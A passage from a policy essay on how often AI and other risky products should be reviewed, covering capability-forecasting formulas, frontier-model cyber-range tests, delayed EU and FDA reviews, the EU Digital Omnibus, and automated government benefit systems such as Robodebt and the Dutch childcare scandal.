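A yearly review is adequate for a danger that is still remote, but it is a poor safeguard on its own when models are already close to posing it. This is why the event triggers in the EU code matter more than its 12-month interval. The AI Act's four-year review cycle can't protect against a fast-moving capability and can only show whether the law's structure still makes sense.

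The formula gives no positive interval for the weapons threshold that Anthropic could not rule out in May 2025, because *k* may already have been 1. In that case, log₂(*k*) is 0 and the deadline had passed *L* months earlier. Anthropic avoided this problem by preparing the stricter safeguards early.

Signatories of the EU code define capability levels for most of the risks they track, and must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level their existing models have reached. They can give a range or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. The code bases this forecasting on the precautionary principle. Where the data don't yet allow a complete assessment, developers should take current trends in research and adoption into account.

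### Where the calculation fails

The least well-supported number in the formula is *k*. Anthropic's first policy required a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the models it tested and the level of concern, an attempt to fix *k* in advance. After a year, the company reported that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that it could not make such predictions confidently with its techniques. It relied on observation and rough forecasts instead, and dropped the specific figure.

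An error in *k* can move the review deadline by months. Suppose the reviewers think the model is a factor of 4 below the danger level when the true figure is 2. With a four-month doubling time, the review is due in one month instead of five. If the true figure is 1.5, the review is already overdue. Uncertainty about *k* is therefore a reason to review sooner and to start preparing safeguards before anyone knows whether they will be needed, which removes the preparation time, *L*, from the calculation.

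*T* also may not match how fast a dangerous ability improves, because METR's figures describe software tasks. A model's ability to help someone grow a virus could improve faster or more slowly. Nobody has enough repeated laboratory trials to measure that ability's doubling time, and it isn't clear what would count as a doubling.

A model can become more dangerous without new training if its developer gives it a web browser, specialised design software or more time to work on each problem. A schedule based only on releases or training compute would miss these changes. Anthropic's 2024 policy partly addressed this by requiring new tests after six months of accumulated improvements to a trained model, even if effective compute had not grown fourfold. Under the EU code, reasons to update a model's report include access to new tools and increases in the computing it uses to answer. These triggers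 work when the developer controls the model, but if the weights are public, other people can build tools that the developer may not hear about.

### A trial that newer models overtook

The formula also assumes that a review takes no time. Most automated tests finish quickly enough that this doesn't matter, but the best evidence on biological risk comes from slow experiments with people. The long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported had an ambiguous result, which Anthropic attributes partly to the time such studies take, because more powerful models are available by the time they end.

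Hong and colleagues published the results of their trial roughly eight months after it started, which gives an idea of the delay. By then, the best models were about 2.2 times as capable as those in the trial if the relevant ability doubles every seven months, or four times as capable if it doubles every four months.

A study that takes *D* months must start within *T* × log₂(*k*) − *L* − *D* months. Suppose there is a factor of 4 to go (*k*), safeguards take three months (*L*) and the study takes eight (*D*). If the doubling time (*T*) is seven months, the study must start within three months, but if it is four months, the study should have started three months ago. In the second case, no schedule for slow trials can work by itself.

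Slow trials can still make fast tests more informative. After a trial, researchers can run quick tests on the models it used, see which scores went with success in the laboratory, and then use the same tests on newer models. This works only if the relationship also holds for models more capable than any in the trial, which it may not. It also requires a trial with enough successes to compare with the test scores, and the trial by Hong and colleagues had too few.

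Researchers could also keep one trial running and replace the models as new ones appear, much as medical platform trials add and drop treatments within a single study. This would save the months researchers spend recruiting people and finding a laboratory for each new trial. But each model would be tested with fewer participants, and even 153 people were too few to give a clear answer about one generation of models.

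### Eight months on the cyber ranges

Sudden jumps are the other serious problem, and the clearest recent case comes from hacking tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that the models try to break into. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network. On December 1, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra did so at a median cost of $168.

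The test was in some ways easier than a real attack because OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. But the network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in, and the institute judged that the result supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for the models' hacking ability. These conditions affect how dangerous the models are in practice, but they do not explain the speed of the change, since GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released publicly in July, never succeeded on the hardest network.

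A yearly review that took place just after the April result would have come round again in April 2027, more than four months after the hardest network fell. A six-month review would have taken place in October and might have caught GPT-6 Astra, depending on when testers got access to it. The institute's report itself came two weeks after the public release of GPT-6.2 Astra, so anyone who relied on the published result as a trigger would have acted late. (The institute may have told OpenAI sooner.)

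The jump from no successes to constant success may partly reflect how the test counts success. Breaking into a company network takes many steps, and one failure can end the attempt. Suppose an attack has 30 independent steps with no second tries. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the whole attack about once in 800 attempts. At 95% per step it succeeds about one time in five, and at 99% about three times in four. The model's skill at each step improves gradually, but its rate of completed attacks stays near zero for a long time and then rises suddenly.

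Reviewers can get more warning by counting how many steps a model completes before it fails, and triggering a reassessment when that count reaches a set number. This helps less if a new model finds a different route into the network. Both Astra models did original security research during the tests, so a new model may not follow the steps the designers had in mind.

A range that a model beats on every run is also no longer a useful measure of progress. The next model can't score higher, so the result will be the same whether it is slightly better at hacking or ten times better. Until the institute builds a harder network or adds active defenders, a trigger based on this range cannot detect further increases in ability.

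## Whether scheduled reviews take place and change the rules

A review schedule is of little use if the review comes late or nobody acts on the result. Hardly any scheduled reviews of AI rules have come due yet, so most of the evidence comes from older fields, where auditors and researchers have compared the deadlines with what happened.

### Late reviews of EU laws

The European Commission, which must write the AI Act's review reports, has often been late in reviewing other laws. In *Ex-post review of EU legislation*, the European Court of Auditors (2018) examined 133 reviews from 2013 to 2016 by the Commission's departments for the environment, industry, home affairs and health. Of the 85 reviews whose timing the auditors report, 69 were late. The average delay was just over a year, and about 16 months for full evaluations.

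Some of the delay came from member states that applied the laws or sent in data late, but the Commission rarely explained the delays to the European Parliament and the Council. Within six months of publication, the Parliament had reacted to 17 of 77 reports and the Council to 27, though both may have used others later.

Even a finished review can go unused. In November 2013, a European Commission review of the rules for approving cars noted that the emissions test might not reflect real driving and that cars could therefore pollute more than the law allowed. Two months later, the Commission published an impact assessment for new emissions rules that did not take this finding into account. The "Dieselgate" scandal over cheating in emissions tests broke in September 2015. The review had not uncovered the cheating, but a more realistic test would probably have made the cheating harder.

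The auditors chose the four departments for their workload and range of experience, and none of the laws concerned frontier models, so the auditors' figures can't be used to predict how late the AI Act's reports will be. But the same delay would matter more for AI, because some capabilities double within months.

### Pesticide approvals that kept being extended

EU law sets a stricter default for pesticides. The approval of an active ingredient expires after at most 10 years, and a renewal lasts at most 15, so a late review should in principle take the product off the market. But the Commission may temporarily extend an approval that would otherwise expire before the renewal decision.

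The European Commission has repeatedly used its power to extend approvals when a review is late, which has kept the products on sale. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Plant protection products* (2025), the Commission extended the approval of dimoxystrobin for the sixth time in 2021. In 2022 it extended the approval of boscalid for the fifth time and that of the weedkiller glyphosate for the fourth.

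Three environmental groups challenged these extensions, and the EU's General Court ruled in their favour on November 19, 2025. It held that an extension is temporary and exceptional, and that the Commission may not grant one automatically or systematically. The Commission must work out how long each review needs instead of granting a series of short extensions. It must also check whether the company seeking renewal helped cause the delay, for example by supplying poor data.

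The campaign group PAN Europe, which brought the dimoxystrobin case, complains in *EU Court rulings should lead to better regulation of pesticides* that the substance lost its approval 10 years too late. It adds that the Commission has continued to propose extensions for many other substances since the ruling. PAN Europe is not a neutral source, but the court's count of extensions supports its main complaint.

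An expiry date on an AI permit would have the same weakness if the officials responsible for a late review could also extend the permit. They would be under pressure to extend it once hospitals or businesses depended on the model. The comparison with pesticides is less useful on timing, because a pesticide molecule stays the same for decades, while a developer would probably replace its model long before a ten-year permit expired.

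### Drugs approved before the proof

The closest parallel to releasing an AI model on incomplete evidence is the accelerated approval of drugs in the United States. Since 1992, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to approve a drug for a serious disease based on its effect on a substitute measure, such as tumour size, that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The manufacturer must then run a trial to confirm the benefit. The drug stays on sale in the meantime, so the manufacturer loses little if the trial is late.

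In *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (2022), the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) counted 278 accelerated approvals up to the end of 2021. Of these, 104 had incomplete confirmatory trials, and 35 of the 104 had at least one trial past its original completion date. The public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid had spent more than $18 billion in four years on the drugs with overdue trials.

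That count understates lateness because it includes trials that were not yet due and leaves out those that finished late. Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome (2023), in *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval*, avoided both problems by looking at 100 required trials that had finished or fallen due by September 2021. Of these, 54 were late.

The result also depends on which deadline researchers use. *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* covers 30 approvals that had waited unusually long for confirmation. It classes 22 of them as on time, but 12 of those were on time only under revised deadlines. Being on time also means little if the deadline is generous. The Alzheimer's drug aducanumab had nine years for its trial, according to *Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials for Therapeutic Agents*.

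A failed trial did not always end an approval either. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* identifies eight non-cancer uses for which a required trial failed to confirm the benefit. Only one lost its approval for that reason, more than 11 years after the FDA granted it. Other trials later supported three of the remaining seven.

Trials finish sooner if they start before approval. In *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025) studied 102 uses of cancer drugs that eventually won full approval. The median wait after accelerated approval was 2.8 years when the confirming trial was already running at that point, and 5.6 years when it was not. Some of this gap is the head start, and companies with promising drugs may also begin their trials earlier. Drugs that prolonged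 life won full approval faster, so Tibau and colleagues advise doctors and patients to treat a long delay as a warning sign. Regulators could reasonably be suspicious of an AI developer's overdue study for the same reason.

Congress changed the rules in December 2022. The FDA can now require that the confirmatory trial be under way before approval, manufacturers must report progress every 180 days instead of every year, and the FDA has a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug. Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026), in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, report that the two withdrawals that manufacturers contested under the old procedure took 11 and 30 months, while the first under the new one took seven. Three cases are too few to measure the law's effect, and the FDA had begun withdrawing more cancer approvals before the law passed.

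Delays also seem to have shortened. Deshmukh and colleagues found 24 unfinished trials past their deadlines in September 2021, with a median delay of 1.8 years. Dardouri and DiStefano, in *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, also found 24 overdue requirements in January 2026, but with a median delay of under five months. The comparison is rough because the two studies selected their trials differently.

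Pressure can still lead regulators to approve a drug after a disappointing trial. Elevidys, a gene therapy for a fatal muscle disease, missed the main goal of the trial meant to confirm its benefit. Some secondary measures improved, though the trial was not designed to test them. Families wanted the drug, and the FDA granted it full approval for patients who could still walk and accelerated approval for those who could not. After several patients died, the FDA demanded a halt to shipments. When families protested, it let treatment resume for patients who could walk.

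The American record is more useful for deciding how to organise reviews than how often to hold them. The median deadline in the study by Deshmukh and colleagues was 3.5 years, long enough for several generations of AI models to appear. A drug also mainly endangers the people who take it, and the FDA can stop its sale. A dangerous model with public weights could harm people who never used it, and it would stay available.

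### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The largest change to the EU AI Act so far came from an amending regulation informally called the Digital Omnibus on AI, not from one of the Act's scheduled review reports. The European Commission put it forward in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), on the same day as the pesticide rulings. The European Parliament approved the final text in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the EU adopted the regulation in July. It entered into force on July 27, six days before the main duties for high-risk systems were due to begin.

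| Provision | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes realistic intimate images of people without their consent | None | December 2, 2026 |
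| Ban on AI that makes child sexual abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |

The 16-month delay for the listed uses will permanently exempt some systems. Under the official text on EUR-Lex, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin must meet them only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A recruitment tool first sold to private employers in 2027 may therefore never have to comply, although it would have had to under the original dates.

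The official reasons for the postponement were practical. Companies that follow the EU's technical standards are legally presumed to comply with the Act, but the standards did not exist. According to the European Parliament's research service, the Commission requested them in May 2023, and the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Member states had also been slow to set up the authorities that would supervise the rules. Lawmakers concluded that keeping the original date would raise companies' costs too much. In explaining the delay, they cited no new evidence that high-risk systems were safer than they had thought.

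Lawmakers added the new bans partly in response to harm. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* reproduces their reasons, which include the spread of "nudification" apps and the abuse they enable at scale. The lawmakers also referred to the Act's requirement to keep its list of banned practices under review. The recitals describe the harm but do not cite studies of its extent.

Political pressure also favoured delay. In ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* (2026), the policy scholar Philip Haynes writes that large technology companies lobbied for more time and simpler rules, and that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, argued that too much regulation was holding back industrial AI. *Governing AI Decision-Making* (Mark and Morison, 2025) had already described a shift towards softer AI rules in the United States, the EU and China since 2024. It draws on prominent policy documents up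 to early 2025, which show the political climate but not why lawmakers voted for the Omnibus. The missing standards were a real problem, but lawmakers could, for example, have started the duties on time and enforced them leniently. Pressure from industry may help explain why they chose a long delay instead.

Some civil society groups criticised the result as a retreat from consumer and human rights. Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and argued that the EU had only given itself more time. Raposo is mostly right about the postponed duties, which remain demanding. But the Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component, reduced overlap with product-safety law and gave the EU's AI Office stronger powers to inspect and fine companies.

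The defence is that companies need to know what compliance involves before they can be expected to comply. *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, from the national standards body Danish Standards, explains that the standards should make it easier to turn legal requirements into working procedures. This is a good argument in the case of small companies, which can't easily devise their own procedures, but a weaker one for large companies, because following the standards is only one way to comply.

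The delay also does not guarantee that the standards will be ready. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, the Commission had wanted the duties for listed uses to begin after a transition period once the standards were available, and by December 2, 2027 at the latest. Lawmakers instead made December 2, 2027 the fixed start date. Companies can plan around a fixed date more easily, but the duties can no longer begin earlier if the standards are ready. If the standards are late again, lawmakers will face the same argument for a second postponement.

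The postponement also leaves later reviews with less evidence. Under the Commission's 2017 guidelines, an evaluation normally needs three full years of data, but even the 2029 report on the whole Act will have only 20 months of data on the listed uses.

There are few other examples from AI. Anthropic's 2026 reassessment of its policy changed the rules, but the company was judging its own commitments. California's first report on its definitions is not yet due. The next section covers Canada's review of its directive on automated decisions.

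### Why some reviews happen

| Case | Who carries out the review | What happens if it is late | What influenced the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU laws | The Commission | The law stays as it is | Evidence in some cases, though lawmakers seldom responded quickly |
| Pesticides | Regulators; the Commission decides on extensions | The approval should lapse, but the Commission has repeatedly extended it | Administrative delay, then lawsuits |
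| Accelerated drug approvals | The manufacturer runs the trial and the FDA decides | The drug stays on sale | Trial results, and sometimes pressure from patients |
| High-risk duties in the AI Act | The Commission proposed the change; Parliament and the Council decided | The duties would have begun on the original date | Missing standards and pressure from industry |

The AI Act is the only case where inaction would have imposed new costs on companies, and lawmakers acted six days before the deadline. In the other three, delays were common and mostly left products on sale or laws unchanged. Four cases can't prove a rule, but they suggest that a deadline gets attention when missing it would hurt someone with influence. That person may want to weaken the precaution rather than see it reviewed well.

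Naming a reviewer is necessary but not enough to ensure a timely review, since the Commission was responsible for all 69 late reviews of EU laws. It also matters whether the reviewer gains from delay. A drug manufacturer gains because it keeps selling the drug until its trial ends, and an AI developer whose model is already on sale would be in the same position.

None of these studies isolates the effect of a budget, though experience with drug trials suggests that securing money and recruiting participants early helps. Kaltenboeck and colleagues describe a small company, Stealth BioTherapeutics, that planned to pay for its confirmatory trial by selling a regulatory voucher it would receive on approval. A trial that depends on approval for its funding is likely to start late. An AI regulator could require developers to fund a follow-up study and start recruiting for it before they release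 a system widely.

Published criteria make delay easier to detect. The FDA counts a trial as under way only if it has a realistic completion date, has made progress and has begun enrolling patients. EU review clauses are often much vaguer, and the auditors could not always tell what kind of report a clause required. Criteria still leave room for discretion, as the approval of Elevidys shows.

A penalty for missing a deadline works only if officials are willing to impose it. The Commission was reluctant to let pesticide approvals lapse, and a regulator might be equally reluctant to switch off an AI model that millions of people use. A milder penalty could be more credible. For example, a developer with an overdue study could keep its existing customers but be barred from adding new ones until it delivered the results. Outsiders also need a way to enforce the deadline. The environmental groups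 won in court, but the ruling on boscalid came more than three years after the extension they had challenged.

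## Rules for governments that use AI themselves

When a tax office or welfare agency runs an automated system, the same government may write the rules, buy the software, judge the results and hear the complaints, whereas a company that releases a dangerous model at least has to answer to a regulator.

The people affected also cannot switch to another provider. A parent who loses a childcare benefit, for example, cannot apply to a different tax office. The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2020)1* (2020), a set of guidelines from a human rights organisation separate from the EU, treats the lack of an opt-out, or negative consequences for opting out, as a reason to class a public system as high risk.

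Government decisions also have legal force. A chatbot's bad advice has no effect unless someone follows it, but a welfare agency can declare that a person owes a debt and take the money from their tax refund, leaving them to appeal.

Software repeats its mistakes across a population. A caseworker who gets 5% of 400 cases wrong harms 20 families, while a program that gets 1% of two million cases wrong harms 20,000. Because the program applies the same rule to everyone, its errors tend to fall on the same kind of person. The Council of Europe points out that a larger population increases the number of people a system gets wrong, and that more data does not automatically make the system more accurate.

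### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents received childcare benefit as an advance and had to show afterwards that they had paid their own share of the cost. Until October 2019, the tax administration applied an all-or-nothing rule. A family that had received €10,000 could have to repay all of it if it failed to document a few hundred euros of its own payments. If officials suspected intent or gross negligence, they also refused the family a payment plan.

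From 2013, a self-learning risk model helped choose which applications to examine. An employee manually checked those with the highest scores but was not told why they had scored high. For part of this period, the model used whether applicants had Dutch nationality as a risk indicator. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory.

The clearest early warning came in August 2017, when the National Ombudsman reported on 232 families. Officials had stopped their benefits in 2014 because they suspected fraud at the families' childminding agency. The Ombudsman found this disproportionately harsh and recommended compensation. A lawyer inside the tax administration had reached much the same conclusion in a memo that March. But the all-or-nothing rule lasted until October 2019, when the highest administrative court for benefit cases abandoned its earlier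 reading of the law, and the risk model stayed in use into 2020. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. An early official estimate was about 26,000 wronged parents, and the count later rose well above that.

The parents had the burden of proof throughout. Officials were in effect taking a strongly precautionary approach to fraud, in which suspicion was enough to justify action. A precautionary rule for the state's own conduct would have reversed that burden, requiring officials to show what was wrong in the individual case before reclaiming money.

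That change would probably have helped more than a better model. Officials could have found the discrimination before launch by comparing how often the model flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. But even families picked at random would have faced ruinous bills under the all-or-nothing rule.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used arithmetic, not machine learning, to calculate welfare overpayments. The agency divided a person's yearly income from tax records by 26 to get a fortnightly average, then compared that average with what the person had reported each fortnight. If the average was higher, the software calculated an overpayment.

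Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and correctly reports no income for 13 fortnights on benefit. The yearly total is A$26,000, so the average is A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 (an invented rate), the software calculates an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in all, even though the student owes nothing. Averaging works for people with a steady income, but people who claim benefits for part of a year often don't have one.

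Before Robodebt, officers usually asked employers for payslips when the records did not match. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find the payslips themselves, sometimes from years earlier. If they did not respond, the department relied on their averaged income. The number of reviews rose from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week.

The first warning came in December 2014, before the scheme existed, when lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that the law did not allow the government to base debts on averaged income. The pilot began in July 2015 anyway. From March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging alone did not prove a debt. The government neither stopped nor appealed, and an appeal might have led to a binding ruling against it. It ended the practice in November 2019, nearly five years after the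 lawyers' advice, and conceded a test case in the Federal Court days later. By the court's later figures, the government had claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million.

Australia's Robodebt scheme should have been an easy case for precaution, because the doubt was about the law, not the unknown effects of a new technology, and would have cost very little to resolve. The government did not ask its Solicitor-General for an opinion until 2019, and the opinion was unfavourable. A rule requiring officials to settle the legal question before launch would have prevented the scheme, or at least forced the agency to prove each debt.

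Robodebt also shows the problem with a state supervising itself. The Commonwealth Ombudsman examined the scheme in 2017 but did not stop it, and a Royal Commission found in 2023 that officials had misled the Ombudsman's office.

### The SyRI ruling

In February 2020, a Dutch court put the burden of justifying SyRI, a fraud-detection system, on the state. SyRI let public bodies combine data on matters such as work, taxes, housing, debts and benefits, and flag people for investigation. The government would not disclose the risk model or its indicators because it feared that cheats would adapt.

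The Hague District Court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights because neither the public nor the court could verify how the system worked. For example, the judges could not check the state's denial that SyRI used self-learning methods.

The civil society groups that sued over SyRI did not have to show that it had wrongly accused anyone. The court said that a state applying new technology has a special responsibility to balance the technology's benefits against its intrusion on private life. This comes close to reversing the burden of proof, though the court based its reasoning on human rights law and not on the precautionary principle.

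In this case too, the Council of State, which advises the government on draft legislation, had warned in 2014 that the planned list of data was so broad that hardly anything fell outside it. The rules then stayed in force for more than five years. The government did not appeal the court's ruling. If it had been required to let independent experts examine the model in confidence before first using it, it could have kept the indicators secret from cheats and still had evidence to give the court.

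### The Council of Europe's recommendation and convention

Two months after the SyRI ruling, the Council of Europe adopted its recommendation, which applies a similar test. It advises states to take "a precautionary approach" and to refuse certain systems when they pose a high risk of irreversible damage or are so opaque that human control and oversight become impractical. A critic can establish opacity of this kind without any evidence of harm.

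Public bodies should assess a system's effects on human rights before they buy it, during development, at regular milestones and while it is in use. Independent experts should review the assessments of high-risk systems, and the public should be able to read those done by or for the state. For public services, officials should also test the system against other ways of doing the job. If an assessment finds a significant risk that nobody can mitigate, public authorities should not use the system. If they are already using it, they should stop at least until adequate safeguards are in place.

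Under a rule like this, the tribunal's 2017 decisions would have been a good reason to suspend Robodebt more than two years before it ended. But an agency can realistically stop using a system only if something can replace it. An agency that has dismissed its caseworkers cannot switch off the software without also stopping payments. The Council of Europe therefore recommends keeping basic services available by non-digital means, both as a backup and as a way for people to opt out.

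The recommendation binds nobody. It asks states to review their progress regularly but sets no interval.

The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, binds the states that ratify it. It covers public authorities and private companies acting on their behalf, but each state chooses how to deal with other companies. It exempts activities that protect national security. States must repeatedly assess and reduce the risks of AI systems to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also assess whether they need a moratorium or ban on uses they consider incompatible with those values.

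This duty only requires a government to consider a ban, and the government decides for itself which uses are incompatible. A government that thought SyRI was lawful would not have had to consider banning it. The duty is still useful to a parliament or campaign group, which can ask to see the assessment. Each state must report to the other parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that.

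### Canada's directive

Canada's federal government has had a much more detailed procedure since April 2019. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires about 97 federal institutions to score each system's likely impact, and a higher score brings stricter duties. Mabkhout (2026) explains in *Directive* that the directive is binding inside the government, where the Treasury Board can withhold funding from a department that ignores it. But it gives no remedy of its own to people whom a system has treated unfairly.

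According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers simple rule-based software as well as AI, which matters after Robodebt. It applies even if an officer makes the final decision, but it does not cover software that only performs calculations or applies clear criteria from legislation, such as a minimum age.

The directive would probably cover averaging, because averaging replaced the judgement of officers who used to ask for payslips and no law prescribed it. But a department that believed averaging was a lawful calculation, as Australian officials claimed to believe, might have decided that the directive did not apply.

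The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt under its own founding law. This gap matters because the agency pays the country's main child benefit, and the Dutch scandal also happened in a tax administration.

The directive itself has a review clause, which at first required a review every six months. According to Mabkhout, this kept staff constantly revising and left too little time to consult anyone properly. The government completed three reviews in the first four years, where a strict six-month schedule would have produced eight. It then lengthened the interval to two years.

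The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* dates the changes from the third review to April 25, 2023 and those from the fourth to June 24, 2025, only two months behind the new schedule. The third review widened the directive's scope and added measures on testing for bias, and the fourth strengthened monitoring and the accountability of senior officials. The next review is due around June 2027. This is a better record than that of the EU laws in the auditors' study, perhaps because the team that runs the directive can amend it without waiting for a legislature.

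Departments had a year to adapt systems they had developed or bought before the 2025 amendments. *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, a guide from Button, a company that sells digital services to governments, gives the deadline as June 24, 2026.

### One benefits system from scoring to reassessment

Suppose a Canadian department wants software that reads applications for a disability benefit and recommends approval or denial to an officer. The directive applies, so the department must complete an impact assessment at the start of the design phase.

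The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is an online questionnaire that assigns a system one of four impact levels. Its 65 risk questions are worth up to 169 points and cover topics such as the data, the algorithm, and how long a decision's effects last and whether they can be reversed. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover consultation and safeguards. If the department earns at least 80% of those 77 points, the tool deducts 15% from the risk score. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level. A score of 25% or less puts a system at level I, meaning little or no impact. Level II extends to 50%, level III to 75%, and level IV, for the gravest effects, covers any higher score.

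The department's system might score as follows (the points are invented):

| Stage | Risk points | Safeguard points | Final score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of design | 96 | 50 | 96, or 57% | III |
| Before launch | 96 | 64 | 81.6, or 48% | II |
| After an extension to existing recipients | 104 | 64 | 88.4, or 52% | III |

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a human to make the final decision at level III. The 2023 version also required approval from the deputy head, the department's most senior official. The department must tell applicants that it uses the system and explain its decisions to them.

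Before launch, the department repeats the assessment to check that it matches the system as built. The department has since added audit trails and consulted disability groups, so it earns the deduction and the system drops to level II. The system still needs a peer review, which the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires at levels II to IV. But the department could now let the software decide applications without an officer. The deduction has this effect on any system with a raw score between about 51% and 59%. Good safeguards are a reason to trust a system more, but it is odd that they can remove the requirement for an officer to make the decision, which is the most important safeguard.

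The department then publishes the assessment and sets a schedule for reviewing it. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat does not prescribe an interval, but suggests more frequent reviews for systems that affect many people, operate in a fast-changing environment or score at level III or IV.

A change to the system can bring the review forward. A year after launch, the department decides to use the software to recheck people who already receive the benefit. Under the scope guide, a change in the population affected calls for a new assessment. The risk score rises because people may now lose money they live on, and the system returns to level III, so an officer must again make the final decision. Routine retraining would not have triggered a reassessment unless it significantly affected how the system works. If many small updates made the software harsher, the department would probably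 find out only through its scheduled reviews and regular monitoring of outcomes.

### Weak points in the Canadian scoring

If officials do not know the answer to a question in the tool, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat instructs them to select the option with the lowest score, which is close to the opposite of precaution. If the department in the example could not answer questions that would have added 12 points, its first score would fall from 96 to 84, just under 50%, and the system would start at level II. With Claude Opus 4, Anthropic instead treated an unresolved question as a reason for stricter safeguards. Canada could do the same by giving unanswered questions the highest score until the department finds the answers.

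The weights also favour technically simple systems. The impact section, which covers rights, health, income and reversibility, carries at most 52 points, fewer than the 55 for data. A system with the maximum score for the project, the decision and its impact, and none for technology or data, would get 82 points, or 49%, which is level II. A real benefits system would get some points for using personal data, and four more points would put it in level III. But a crude program with simple data could do as much harm as Robodebt and still score lower than a sophisticated one that did less harm.

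Having a human make the final decision may protect people less than it seems to. Mabkhout notes that officials tend to trust automated results because they appear objective, and that the directive does nothing specific about this. The Dutch employees who checked high-scoring applications, for example, could hardly question a score when they did not know the reasons for it.

Departments score their own systems, and it is hard to tell how many comply. Mabkhout compares a federal register of more than 400 AI systems with the 32 impact assessments that departments had published by early 2026, and concludes that the directive has had a fairly limited effect so far. The compliance rate is higher than 32 in 400, because the register includes systems that are still in development or make no decisions about people, but 32 is still a small number six years after the assessments became compulsory.

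### The American deadline and its waivers

In the United States, the White House's Office of Management and Budget sets the rules for federal agencies' use of AI. Its memorandum M-25-21, of April 3, 2025, replaced a Biden administration memorandum from the year before. The new memorandum's stricter duties apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal, material or similarly significant effects on people's rights or safety. The memorandum presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including decisions about access to government benefits.

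Agencies had one year, until April 3, 2026, to adopt minimum practices for these systems. They must test a system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. The impact assessment must include a schedule for reassessment and a review by someone in the agency who did not work on the system.

An agency must stop using any high-impact system that does not meet the minimum practices. This default is stronger than anything in the Canadian directive. It works like a sunset clause because the system's supporters have to act to keep it running.

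An agency's chief AI officer may waive one or more of the practices for a particular system on either of two grounds. The first is that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, as it might if a test period left a hospital without a working alarm. This fits a precautionary approach, which must also count the dangers of withholding a system. The second is that compliance would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical agency operations. A welfare agency with a large backlog could easily make that argument, and the official who judges it works for the same agency.

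The memorandum somewhat reduces the risk from waivers by requiring the chief AI officer to explain each one in writing, report it to the Office of Management and Budget and reassess it every year. The agency must also publish a summary. Separately, the memorandum exempts pilots from the minimum practices under certain conditions, including limits on their size and duration.

The AI in Government Act of 2020 requires the Office of Management and Budget to update the memorandum's guidance every two years, so the next update is due by April 2027.

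### The EU's rights assessment

The EU AI Act classes software as high-risk if public authorities use it to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The word "reclaim" covers what went wrong in both the Netherlands and Australia. Once the postponed duties begin in December 2027, a public body must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before it first uses such a system. (Private companies that provide public services must do so too.)

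The assessment has to describe how and how often the body will use the system, which groups it may affect, what specific harm it could do to them, who will oversee it, and what the body will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The body then notifies the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. The body can start using the system once it has done the assessment, without the authority's approval.

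The Act sets no interval for repeating the assessment. A public body must update the assessment if anything it describes changes or goes out of date. Extending the system to a new group of claimants would require an update, but a body that does not monitor its system may not notice that the harm is worse than it predicted. Each member state also decides whether its public bodies can be fined, so a government can exempt itself from the main penalty that companies face.

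### Robodebt under each set of rules

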